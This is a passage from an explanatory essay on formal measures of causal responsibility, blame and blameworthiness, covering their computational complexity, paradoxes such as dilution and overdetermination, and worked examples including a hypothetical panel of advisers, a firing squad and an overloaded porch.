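When there is no evidence about an agent's intentions, Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that it meant to do its job, which clears the cable contractor. One can also assign probabilities to whether the agent meant to do its job or not and take the expected degree of responsibility, which is how Chockler and Halpern define blame.

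### How hard the degree is to compute

The formula for the panel is simple because the advisers are interchangeable. In a model with less regular equations, computing the degree of responsibility requires a search for the smallest set of changes, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional variable.

The search is manageable if one only wants contributions with a high degree. Checking whether a degree is at least 1/3, for example, only requires trying changes to every set of up to two other variables. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman expect small cases like this to be the most useful in practice. For formulas in which each variable appears only once, they also give a method whose running time is proportional to the formula's length. It works upwards from the individual variables, recording at each step the fewest changes that would reverse the result so far and the fewest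 that would make the chosen variable critical.

Finding the exact degree in an arbitrary model is harder. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if, given suitable evidence, one can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. In binary models, where every variable has two possible values, "Is the degree at least 1/k?" is in NP under the original definition, and the evidence is a small enough set of changes. There are only about as many possible degrees as variables, so one can find the right one by repeatedly halving the range, which takes a number of questions proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input. The class of problems that one can solve this way is FP^NP[log n], and Chockler and colleagues prove that computing the degree is "complete" for it, or as hard as anything in the class.

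In general models, whose variables can have more than two values, the problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. AC2(b) requires that the outcome still happen after any resetting of the variables in Z to their actual values, so the question is whether there is a set of changes such that, for every resetting, the outcome still happens. Questions of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Binary models are easier because, as Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz had shown, one can skip the resetting check.

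Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) show in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that the 2005 update to the definition removes this advantage, because it also requires checking every partial version of the changes to W, even in binary models. The update also allows causes with several parts. Confirming that no smaller part would suffice raises the difficulty again, to a class based on D₂ᵖ, which combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with the negation of another.

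| Definition of cause | Type of model | Difficulty of computing the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Binary | FP^NP[log n]-complete |
| Original (2001) | General | FP^Σ₂ᵖ[log n]-complete |
| Updated (2005), single-event causes | Binary or general | FP^Σ₂ᵖ[log n]-complete |
| Updated (2005), causes of any size | Binary or general | FP^D₂ᵖ[log n]-complete |
| Modified (2015) | General | FP^Σ₂ᵖ[log n]-complete |
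| Modified (2015) | Monotone | FP^NP[log n]-complete |
| Modified (2015) | Conjunctive | Polynomial time |

If any of the complete problems in the table could be solved in polynomial time, so could every problem in NP. These complexity results do not establish how much longer than polynomial time the calculation must take. They also concern the worst case, so the calculation may be easy for many models.

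The last two rows come from Alechina and colleagues. A monotone model is a binary model whose equations use "and" and "or" but never "not". Both the panel and the team plans are monotone, since an extra argument in favour never stops the action and an extra willing agent never ruins a plan. A simple procedure quickly finds a cause in a monotone model. It starts with all the variables that equal 1, since setting them all to 0 would certainly prevent the outcome, and removes them from the set one at a time whenever setting the rest to 0 would still prevent it. The variables left in the set are a cause. However, this cause may not include the agent in question, and if it does, a smaller cause may include that agent too. Deciding whether a particular agent's degree reaches a given value is still NP-complete, even for team plans.

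Conjunctive models use only "and", like the panel with q = 5. If the outcome happens, every contribution to it is critical and has a degree of 1. If it does not happen, there is exactly one cause, made up of all the missing contributions, and each has a degree of 1/k, where k is the number missing. Team plans are conjunctive when there is only one way to make each task possible.

### Searching through sequences of decisions

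When agents act repeatedly and respond to one another, changing an early action can change what everyone sees and does afterwards. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) study this setting in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, where each agent sees only part of the situation. Under their definition, a changed action can be part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the hypothetical case as it actually had. Otherwise, the action belongs to the altered circumstances. An agent's degree of responsibility is the number of its actions in the cause divided by the total number of changed actions, including those in the altered circumstances, for whichever set of changes makes this fraction largest.

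Triantafyllou and Radanovic approximate these degrees with Monte Carlo tree search, which searches a tree of possibilities and concentrates on the branches that have looked most promising so far. They tested it on three card games, Euchre, Spades and a team version of Goofspiel. It almost always did better than random search and brute force when computing time was limited.

The method also requires the context, including the chance events that influenced the agents' choices. When the record of play doesn't determine these events, Triantafyllou and Radanovic sample contexts consistent with the record and average the resulting degrees. If too many contexts fit the record, the average can be far from the true degrees, even with unlimited computing time.

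## Where counting the fewest changes gives odd verdicts

When three advisers on the majority panel argue for the harmful action and two argue against it, each advocate's degree of responsibility is 1. The first three advisers do the same thing in the next two cases, but their degree of responsibility drops to 1/3 if the two dissenters change sides, and to 1/8 if the panel grows to ten advocates and three are still enough.

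### Diluting responsibility by adding allies

An adviser that wanted a low degree of responsibility would have a reason to persuade others to agree with it. Adviser 1 could cut its own degree by two thirds by persuading the two dissenters, although it would then have done more to bring about the harm.

Chockler and Halpern mention two principles of American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, that conflict with this verdict. The first is that a wrongdoer's responsibility for an injury is not reduced when someone else's wrongdoing also caused it. The second is joint and several liability, which lets the owner of the broken bottle recover its full price from one thrower.

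Joint and several liability is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems. If ten advocates each owed an eighth of a victim's loss and nine of them were bankrupt, the victim would get only an eighth. The doctrine prevents this by making the solvent advocate pay the whole loss. That rule settles who bears the risk of a bankrupt wrongdoer, and a court could adopt it while believing that each advocate was only slightly responsible. The first principle is a more direct objection, since it concerns responsibility itself. Chockler and Halpern accept that in some cases it leaves no room for degrees below 1.

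They also expect that a court would hold Billy partly responsible when his rock arrives just after Suzy's, although his degree of responsibility is 0. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, describe a rival game-based measure that gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each. One reason they see to prefer it is that both children did the same thing with the same information.

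A defender of Chockler and Halpern's measure can reply that it was only meant to show how far the outcome was from depending on one adviser. Somebody trying to prevent the harm would have to change one mind when there are three advocates, three minds when there are five, and eight when there are ten. This number is useful, but it describes the whole panel more than it describes adviser 1.

Recruiting also no longer lowers the recruiter's own degree if the model includes who persuaded whom. Suppose advisers 4 and 5 argue for the action only because adviser 1 does, so that A₄ = A₁ and A₅ = A₁. Setting A₁ to 0 now leaves only advisers 2 and 3 in favour, and the human does not act. Adviser 1's degree is therefore 1 again. The recruiting still lowers the degrees of advisers 2 and 3, from 1 to 1/2 under the original count or to 1/3 under the modified one.

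### Totals that depend on the rule

With a threshold of three, the advocates' degrees of responsibility add up to 3 for three advocates, 5/3 for five and 5/4 for ten, so the total falls as the number of wrongdoers rises. On the unanimous five-adviser panel, the total also depends on the threshold q. If each adviser had to pay a $900 loss multiplied by its degree of responsibility, the victim would receive $900 under q = 1, $1,500 under q = 3 and $4,500 under q = 5.

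Those last two payments would be absurd because compensation has a natural total, the size of the loss. Responsibility has no obvious equivalent. An assassin who shoots somebody alone is fully responsible for the death. If a second assassin fires a fatal shot at the same moment, it is hard to see why that should halve the first one's responsibility. Some philosophers conclude that how responsible a person is depends only on that person's own connection with the outcome. If they are right, both assassins can be fully responsible, and a total of 2 is not a problem.

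Nobody can consistently object both to dilution and to totals above 1. If n identical advocates split a fixed total of 1, each gets 1/n, so every new recruit reduces everyone else's share. Anyone who thinks that recruits should not change the others' shares has to let the total grow. Chockler and Halpern's measure is open to both objections, since its totals vary and it also dilutes responsibility.

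Rescaling the degrees to add up to 1 would give each adviser on the unanimous panel 1/5 under all three rules. An adviser with a veto would score the same as one whose colleagues could each have secured the outcome alone, even though the measure was designed to distinguish the two.

### Votes of 1–0 and 100–99

A degree of 1 can look wrong too. If only one person votes and Mr. B wins 1–0, that voter has a degree of responsibility of 1, but so does each of his hundred supporters if he wins 100–99. Chockler and Halpern imagine one of the hundred protesting that many other people also voted for Mr. B. They report that Halpern was working with the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that would use the Shapley value to separate the two cases.

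Each of the hundred could have prevented the victory by voting differently, just as the lone voter could. But the lone voter's vote was enough to elect Mr. B, while each of the hundred needed 99 other votes. The measure counts only the changes required to make a vote critical, not how many other votes were needed for the victory.

An advocate's score could instead be 1/q, where q is the size of the smallest set of arguments that guarantees the action.

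| Case | Advocates (n) | Needed (q) | Chockler and Halpern's degree, 1/(n − q + 1) | Alternative, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vote of 100–99 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1/100 |
| Panel, q = 1 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Panel, q = 3 | 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Panel, q = 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 |
| Larger panel, q = 3 | 10 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/3 |

The alternative separates the two elections and removes dilution, because an advocate scores 1/3 whether it has two, four or nine allies. But it reverses the order of the three rules on the five-adviser panel. An adviser with a veto could have stopped the harm by itself, yet it now gets the lowest score, which would badly mislead an engineer looking for single points of failure.

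Suppose two assassins fire together and kill their victim. If either bullet would have been fatal by itself, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each assassin a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it took both bullets to kill him, each gets a degree of 1. For moral purposes, the opposite order has some appeal, since one might think that a killer who needed help did less of the killing.

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein argues that it is indeterminate which causal relation people use when they judge moral responsibility, and that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the morally relevant differences in contribution. The two columns of scores fit her first claim well, because both are reasonable measures of how much an adviser contributed, yet they differ in almost every case.

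### The overloaded porch

So far, every contribution has been the same size. Chockler and Halpern's example of unequal contributions is a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100 pounds, and it collapses. They write that their definition gives each person a degree of 1/2, although intuitively the one who dumped 900 pounds is more responsible. Their repair is to give each variable X a weight, wt(X), and to define the degree of responsibility as

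wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)),

where W is the lightest set of other variables for which condition AC2 holds. If every variable has a weight of 1, this is the original measure.

The numbers in the example are wrong. The two loads come to 1,000 pounds, one pound more than the porch can bear, so the porch would have survived if either person had stayed away. Both loads are therefore critical, and the definition gives each person a degree of 1. No other variable has to change, so W is empty, wt(W) is 0, and the weights make no difference. The formula gives 900/900 for one person and 100/100 for the other. Chockler and Halpern's 2003 preprint and the 2004 journal version both give the limit as 999 pounds and the degree as 1/2.

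The printed degree would be correct for a porch that could bear only 99 pounds, which may be the intended example. Either load alone would then have been enough to collapse it. The 900-pound load becomes critical only if the other 100 pounds are removed, so its weighted degree is 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9. The 100-pound load gets 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1.

| What the porch can bear | Original degrees (900 lb, 100 lb) | Weighted degrees (900 lb, 100 lb) |
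|---|---|---|
| 99 pounds | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 500 pounds | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 999 pounds | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The middle row assumes that each person could have dumped either the whole load or nothing. Under that assumption, the 100 pounds made no difference and could not have made any.

The weights therefore help only when the collapse was overdetermined. In the published porch example, anyone who thinks the 900 pounds matter more still needs another repair or has to give up the intuition. There is some reason to give it up, since each person could have saved the porch by leaving out a single pound.

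A second example in the journal version seems to contain a similar slip. A throws a lit cigarette into the bracken near a forest. Just as the fire is about to go out, B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré treat only B as a cause. Chockler and Halpern say that A is also a cause if B would not have started a fire without seeing A's, but put A's degree of responsibility at only 1/2. In the simplest model of that story, there is no fire without the cigarette, so A's degree should be 1.

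Neither slip affects the definition, but both go in the same direction. The measure does not split responsibility among the people involved, but when a harm requires two people, even the measure's inventors can be tempted to assign 1/2 to each.

### Counting every way to prevent the outcome

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes that would make a contribution critical. The number of such sets, or of slightly larger ones, doesn't affect it.

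Suppose a panel has seven advisers, all of whom argue for the action. The human would abandon it if advisers 1 and 2 both objected, or if adviser 3 and at least two of advisers 4 to 7 did. Adviser 1's argument becomes critical once adviser 2 changes sides, so its degree is 1/2. Adviser 3 needs two colleagues to change sides, so its degree is 1/3. But any two of advisers 4 to 7 would do, so adviser 3 has six ways to help stop the action, while adviser 1 has only one.

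Baier and colleagues think a contributor can be more influential if it has more ways to make a difference, because it then depends less on any particular colleague. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, give a more extreme comparison from software verification, where the contributors are the states of a system. A state that could make the difference through a single set of size 3 outranks one that could do so through hundreds of sets of size 4. They prefer the Shapley value, which reverses this order.

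Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, keep Chockler and Halpern's approach but count all the causes. Their agents act repeatedly, as in Triantafyllou and Radanovic's card games. For each cause, they divide the number of the agent's own actions in the cause by the size of the cause plus the number of other agents' actions that have to be different in the altered circumstances. The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average of these fractions over all the causes, with 0 for any cause in which the agent takes no part.

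On the seven-adviser panel, there are seven causes. If we count each cause once, adviser 1 gets 1/2 from one of them and nothing from the other six, for an average of 1/14. Adviser 3 gets 1/3 from six of them, for an average of 2/7, which is four times as high.

The new method has a surprising effect on the original panel. When n advisers argue for the action, each cause consists of n − q + 1 of their arguments. Each adviser belongs to a fraction (n − q + 1)/n of the causes and gets 1/(n − q + 1) from each of those, so its average is always

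1/n.

All five unanimous advisers therefore get 1/5, whether the human needs one, three or five advocates. The method does distinguish the lone voter, who gets 1, from the hundred voters, who get 1/100 each. But recruiting allies still lowers an adviser's score, and having a veto no longer raises it. The scores add up to 1 here because the advisers act at the same time and each controls a single argument, but Triantafyllou and colleagues note that their degrees don't always have to.

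Averaging can also handle the 999-pound porch, which the weights could not. If every pound of garbage counts as a separate action, there are 1,000 causes, because leaving out any one pound would have saved the porch. The first person is involved in 900 of them and the second in 100, so their degrees are 0.9 and 0.1.

### An agent that lowers its own score

The same paper describes how an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being more determined to cause harm. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first, and the victim dies. If he would have done nothing at the second chance even after passing up the first, then changing his first action would have saved the victim, and his degree is 1. If he would have poisoned the water at the second chance instead, both actions would have to be different for the victim to survive, so his degree under Chockler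 and Halpern's count is only 1/2.

This is another case of dilution, but here the assassin is his own backup. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent it by excluding an agent's own actions in the altered circumstances from k, so the assassin's degree is 1 in both cases. This doesn't prevent dilution if a second assassin is waiting to use the second chance, because k still includes other people's actions.

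Counting every cause requires deciding what makes two causes different. Triantafyllou and colleagues tried several answers on a card game between two teams of two. In each round, somebody turns up a prize card, all four players choose a card, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. In one game, every player matched the prize in every round, which produced a 0–0 draw. Triantafyllou and colleagues treated the players on one team as the agents and asked how responsible each was for failing to win. They list 19 combinations, each consisting of a cause, the cards the agents could have played instead, and any other changes required. The different methods give the following degrees of responsibility when applied to that list.

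| What the method counts | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the smallest set of changes (Chockler and Halpern) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each cause once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Each cause once for every alternative choice of cards | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| All 19 combinations | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The first agent could have won the game for its team by changing only its opening card. The second agent needed two changes, but it had more opening cards to choose from and more ways to win with them. Methods that count more of these possibilities assign less responsibility to the first agent and more to the second. It is not clear that this is an improvement. The first agent had the simplest way to win, yet its degree of responsibility falls by two thirds, largely because its partner had so many complicated ways to win.

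Counting every cause also makes it more damaging to identify one wrongly. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches him choose the water, poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that no smaller set of changes would prevent the outcome, and here changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

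They then tested how much these mistaken causes matter in 250 simulated games. Removing them could greatly change the degrees under the methods that average over all causes. Under Chockler and Halpern's count, it changed the degrees in only one game, presumably because a cause with unnecessary parts is seldom the smallest. The modified definition also sometimes treats an action as part of a cause although the agent would have had different information when choosing it. In a different test, correcting this affected Chockler and Halpern's degrees more than those from the other methods.

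### Splitting one adviser into three arguments

The result for the 999-pound porch depended on giving each pound its own variable. With one variable per person, there are only two causes, and averaging gives each person 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also depends on how the variables are chosen.

Suppose adviser 1 gives the human one argument and adviser 2 gives three, and any one of the four is enough to persuade the human. If the model has one variable for each adviser, one change makes adviser 1's argument critical, so its degree is 1/2. If the model has a separate variable for each of adviser 2's arguments, all three have to be removed before adviser 1's argument becomes critical, so its degree falls to 1/4, even though the advisers said the same things in both cases.

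Merging variables has the opposite effect. Chockler and Halpern point out that when Mr. B wins 11–0, voter 1's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2 if the model has one variable for voter 1 and another for the remaining ten voters together. The degree rises because any change to those ten votes now counts as a single change.

They suggest that suitable weights would solve this problem. This works well for the two advisers, because if each of adviser 2's arguments has a weight of 1/3, the three together weigh as much as adviser 1's single argument, and adviser 1's degree returns to 1/2. Weights work less well for the election. The obvious weight for a variable representing ten voters is 10, but this gives voter 1 a degree of 1/(10 + 1) = 1/11, because the formula counts the whole group even though only half of it has to switch. A weight of 5 gives the right answer, 1/6, but choosing that weight requires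 already knowing how many voters have to switch.

Another way to repair the two-adviser example is to add a variable for adviser 2's decision to argue for the action and make the adviser's three arguments depend on it. Changing that decision removes all three arguments, so adviser 1's degree of responsibility is again 1/2. This seems right if the question is what would have happened had adviser 2 behaved differently. If the three arguments could have failed separately, perhaps because each relied on a different study, an engineer might still prefer 1/4, because three things had to go differently before the action depended on adviser 1.

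Halpern's *Actual Causality* devotes a chapter to constructing models, including how to choose variables and their possible values. His view that people should argue about which model is better is convincing when the models differ on the facts, such as whether one adviser was copying another. It is less convincing here, because a model with one variable for adviser 2 and a model with three can represent the same facts about what was said and what would have persuaded the human.

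Adviser 1's argument is a cause in both models, so they disagree only about its degree of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern themselves warn that responsibility and blame are even more sensitive to the choice of variables than causation is. Two investigators who compare degrees of responsibility therefore need to agree beforehand on what counts as one change. For a panel, the natural choice is one change per adviser, but that is a decision about whom to hold responsible and does not follow from the definition.

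## Degree of blame and degree of blameworthiness

An adviser's degree of responsibility depends on how its colleagues argued, even if it could not have known what they would do. Two other measures depend on what the agent believed when it acted. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness depends on how much the agent's action raised the probability of the outcome.

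### Averaging over what the agent thought possible

An agent can be unsure about the context, such as whether a patient has high blood pressure, and about the equations, such as what a certain drug does to people who have it. Chockler and Halpern therefore describe an agent's beliefs with a set of situations, each made up of a causal model M and a context u, and a probability Pr(M, u) for each situation. They call this an epistemic state. The degree of blame for an action is

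Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u),

where the sum covers every situation in the set, and dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility that the action would have for the outcome in that situation. In other words, blame is expected responsibility.

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle held a live bullet and the others held blanks, and none of the marksmen knew which was which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each marksman considered ten situations possible, one for each rifle that might hold the bullet, and his own shot kills the prisoner in only one of them. If he thought all ten equally likely, his degree of blame is (1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × 0) = 1/10.

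When an agent's beliefs are mistaken, the degrees of responsibility and blame can be at opposite ends of the scale. A marksman who was certain that he had a blank, but had the bullet, has a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0. The values are reversed for a marksman who was certain that he had the bullet but had a blank.

Degree of blame also addresses the objection that Suzy and Billy have different degrees of responsibility for the broken bottle even though they did the same thing with the same information. If each child thought the two rocks were equally likely to arrive first, each has a degree of blame of 1/2 under the original way of counting changes.

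In Chockler and Halpern's own version, Suzy considers four situations equally likely. Her degree of responsibility is 0 if Billy's rock has already broken the bottle, 1/2 if the two rocks hit together, 1 if hers hits first, and 1 if Billy doesn't throw. Her degree of blame is the average of these four values, 5/8.

### Which beliefs to use

The formula works with any set of beliefs, including beliefs the agent never had. One example is the doctor whose patient died from a documented side effect that he didn't know about. In none of the situations he considered possible did the drug cause a death, so his degree of blame is 0 relative to his own beliefs but quite high relative to the beliefs he should have had.

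Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example in which a man drives after several beers and runs over a pedestrian. He may honestly have thought an accident unlikely, but they don't want to use his estimate. Their definition, like the earlier one, can be used with whichever probabilities one considers appropriate.

A third option is to use the agent's beliefs after the event. Suppose Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold would cost Glenn $300. Beforehand, the spraying has a 10% chance of giving Glenn a cold he would otherwise have avoided, so the expected damage is $30. Then Glenn catches a cold. Of every 30 people who would catch a cold next to a sprayed field, 20 would have caught it anyway, so Joe's degree of blame is now 1/3 and the expected damage is $100.

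According to Chockler and Halpern, each of the three sets of beliefs is relevant under some legal theory. Hindsight seems better suited to compensation than to blame. Under q = 5, an adviser that relied on a falsified safety report has a degree of blame of 1 in hindsight, because the action depended on its argument. The degree is 0 relative to what it believed, and also relative to what it should have believed, since it could not have detected the forgery. The negligent doctor's case is different because his beliefs were not the ones he should have had.

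Deciding what somebody should have believed is a separate philosophical problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether a blameworthy person must be aware that the conduct is wrong all things considered, or whether it might be enough to believe that the conduct has the features that make it wrong, or merely to be able to notice them. The strictest standard would clear the doctor and the weakest probably would not, but neither measure of blame helps to choose a standard.

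### How much the action raised the probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with the alternatives. Let a be what the agent did and a′ something else it could have done. The first ingredient is

δ = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′)),

which is how much more likely the outcome was under a than under a′, or 0 if it was no more likely.

The second ingredient is cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and did nothing. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and impossible if he sacrificed himself, so δ = 1, yet people don't usually blame someone in Bob's position. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore give each action an expected cost c, which can include effort, danger and distress, and define the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ as

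δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

The number N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action, determines how much costs reduce blameworthiness. Suppose arguing for the harmful action would cost an adviser nothing, and arguing against it would cost 60 units. If N = 100, the adviser keeps 40% of the blameworthiness it would otherwise have had. If N = 600, it keeps 90%. The discount shrinks toward zero as N grows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the right size of the discount is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary from case to case. Because N is larger than any cost, the discount never removes all of the blameworthiness, and even Bob keeps a little.

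Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if a bystander does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. Ignoring costs, if he does nothing, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five, because pulling the lever would have improved only the sixth person's chance of survival.

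Intention is separate from blameworthiness in this account because either can be present without the other. Somebody who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for that one death, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, but did not intend it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome, and this person would have pulled the lever even if the one on the side track had been sure to survive. An example adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows intention without blameworthiness. Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones was certain of this, his degree of blameworthiness for Smith's death is 0, though he fully intended to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep the two concepts separate because it isn't clear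 how to combine them into a single judgement.

### Both measures on the panel

This example uses the majority panel (q = 3) and assigns zero cost to arguing against the action. Adviser 1 argues for the action. Beforehand, it believed that each of the other four advisers would independently do the same with probability 0.9.

| Others in favour | Probability | Does the human act if adviser 1 argues for? | And if it argues against? | Adviser 1's degree of responsibility |
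|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6561 | Yes | Yes | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.2916 | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.0037 | No | No | 0 |

The degree of blame is the average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities:

(0.6561 × 1/3) + (0.2916 × 1/2) + (0.0486 × 1) = 0.2187 + 0.1458 + 0.0486 ≈ 0.41.

The degree of blameworthiness comes from comparing the two middle columns. If adviser 1 argues for the action, the human takes it with probability 0.6561 + 0.2916 + 0.0486 = 0.9963. If adviser 1 argues against it, the probability is 0.6561 + 0.2916 = 0.9477. The difference is 0.0486, or about 0.049.

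Only the row with two others in favour contributes to that difference, because it is the only one in which adviser 1's argument is critical. On the panel, the degree of blameworthiness therefore equals the probability that the argument is critical. The degree of blame includes the same 0.0486 plus an amount for the cases in which the action would have gone ahead anyway. That amount is almost nine tenths of the total here.

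If adviser 1 is certain that the other four will argue for the action, only the top row applies, so adviser 1's degree of blame is 1/3 and its degree of blameworthiness is 0.

| Rule | Blame (others at 0.9) | Blameworthiness (others at 0.9) | Blame (others certain) | Blameworthiness (others certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0.22 | 0.0001 | 1/5 | 0 |
| q = 3 | 0.41 | 0.049 | 1/3 | 0 |
| q = 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |

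Degree of blame and degree of blameworthiness agree when q = 5, because every adviser then has a veto and the action can't be overdetermined. They also agree about the firing squad, where the prisoner's death can't be overdetermined either. A marksman would have a 1/10 chance of saving the prisoner by holding his fire, so his degree of blameworthiness is also 1/10.

Blameworthiness is much easier to compute than blame. One solves the equations once for each available action in each situation the agent considers possible, then adds up the probabilities. Blame requires a search for the fewest changes in each of those situations. Chockler and Halpern prove that, even in binary models, computing blame is as hard as any problem that can be solved in polynomial time using NP queries made all at once.

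### When everybody expects everybody else to do wrong

The zeros in the last column of the table are hard to accept. All five advisers argued for an action they knew to be harmful, opposing it would have cost them nothing, and none of them is blameworthy for the result. The objection runs as follows:

1. Each adviser is justifiably certain that the other four will argue for the action.
2. Four arguments are enough under the majority rule, so no adviser can make the harm less likely by arguing against it.
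3. An agent is blameworthy for a harm only to the extent that it could have made the harm less likely.
4. Therefore, no adviser is blameworthy for the harm.
5. But the five of them knowingly brought the harm about and could easily have avoided it, so at least one of them is blameworthy for it.

The last two statements contradict each other, so something has to go.

In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, if more than a couple of fishermen fail to limit their catch, the fish stocks will collapse and nobody will be allowed to fish the following year. All of them overfish, and the stocks collapse. Each fisherman who expected the others to overfish has a very low degree of blameworthiness, and it gets lower as the number of fishermen grows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it "somewhat disconcerting" that each of n fishermen could have a degree of blameworthiness much lower than an equal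 share of 1/n.

The degree of blame does better on this example. If any three of a hundred fishermen can ruin the stocks by overfishing, and each is certain that all the others will overfish, then each has a degree of blame of 1/(100 − 3 + 1) = 1/98. This is very close to an equal share, but still small for someone who knowingly helped to destroy a fishery.

One could attack the first premise, because people are rarely entitled to be certain about what others will do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make this point about a voter who helps to elect a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway. They think a degree of 0 is reasonable if the army was sure to succeed, but nobody could be sure of that. This objection makes little difference in the panel case, where an adviser that gives each colleague a 0.99 probability of behaving badly still has a degree of blameworthiness of only about 0.0006.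 Each adviser becomes less blameworthy for behaving badly as it expects worse behavior from the others.

Even if each adviser ought to presume that its colleagues will behave well, no such presumption will make the advisers seriously blameworthy. An adviser that gives each colleague a probability of only 0.1 has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.0486, the same as with 0.9, because its argument then looks almost certain to fail. If p is the probability it gives each colleague, its degree is 6p²(1 − p)², which peaks at 0.375 when p is one half.

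The fifth premise can also be challenged. One might say that each adviser is to blame for arguing as it did, but not for the harm. Or one might say that the group is to blame for the harm, which is the answer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner sketch for the fishermen. The first reply concedes a lot, because someone injured by the action would learn that five advisers had behaved badly and that none of them was to blame for the injury.

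### Beckers's reply: avoid causing it anyway

Beckers rejects the third premise. He imagines a highly trained firing squad of ten, this time with every rifle loaded. Each marksman knows that the prisoner will die even if he doesn't shoot, so none of them raises the probability of the death. If responsibility required raising that probability, none of the ten would be responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. He thinks an agent should avoid causing an outcome if it can, even when it can't make the outcome less likely.

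On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action was a CNESS cause of it (the version of the NESS test that also requires the action to have made some difference) and the agent believed that it had an alternative for which one of the following was true:

- the outcome was less likely under the alternative; or
- the outcome was equally likely under the alternative, but the alternative was less likely to be a cause of it.

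Each adviser on the unanimous majority panel meets this condition even if it was certain that the others would support the action. Arguing against the action would have left the probability of harm at 1, but the adviser would not have been one of the causes. The second clause also has a practical argument in its favor. If all five advisers act to avoid responsibility in Beckers's sense, they all argue against the action and it does not happen, contrary to what they expected of one another. If they only try to avoid raising the probability of harm, they may all support the action, as they expected.

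Braham and van Hees look only at whether the agent could have been less likely to cause the outcome. Beckers argues that the probability of the outcome itself also matters, even if the aim is to avoid causing it. The example is a bomb with two switches and three detonators. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that somebody else will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which guarantees an explosion. Switch 1 stays off, and the bomb explodes.

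| The assassin's choice | Probability of an explosion | Probability that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If switch 2 is on, the bomb is certain to explode, but his choice causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off. If switch 1 is on, detonator 3 sets off the bomb without his help. If switch 2 is off, the bomb explodes only if switch 1 is on. Detonators 1 and 3 then both work, and detonator 1 works only because he left switch 2 off, so leaving it off counts as a cause. By turning switch 2 on, he therefore minimized the probability that he would cause the explosion, even though he made the explosion certain, and he would not be blameworthy under Braham and van Hees's condition.

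The example depends on strange wiring. Detonator 1 never affects whether the bomb explodes, since detonator 3 works whenever detonator 1 does, and if we remove detonator 1 from the model, leaving switch 2 off no longer causes anything. But Beckers needs only one case in which the two aims conflict, and it is hard to believe that somebody who raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1 could defend himself by pointing to how the detonators were wired. This is why his definition puts the probability of the outcome first and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties.

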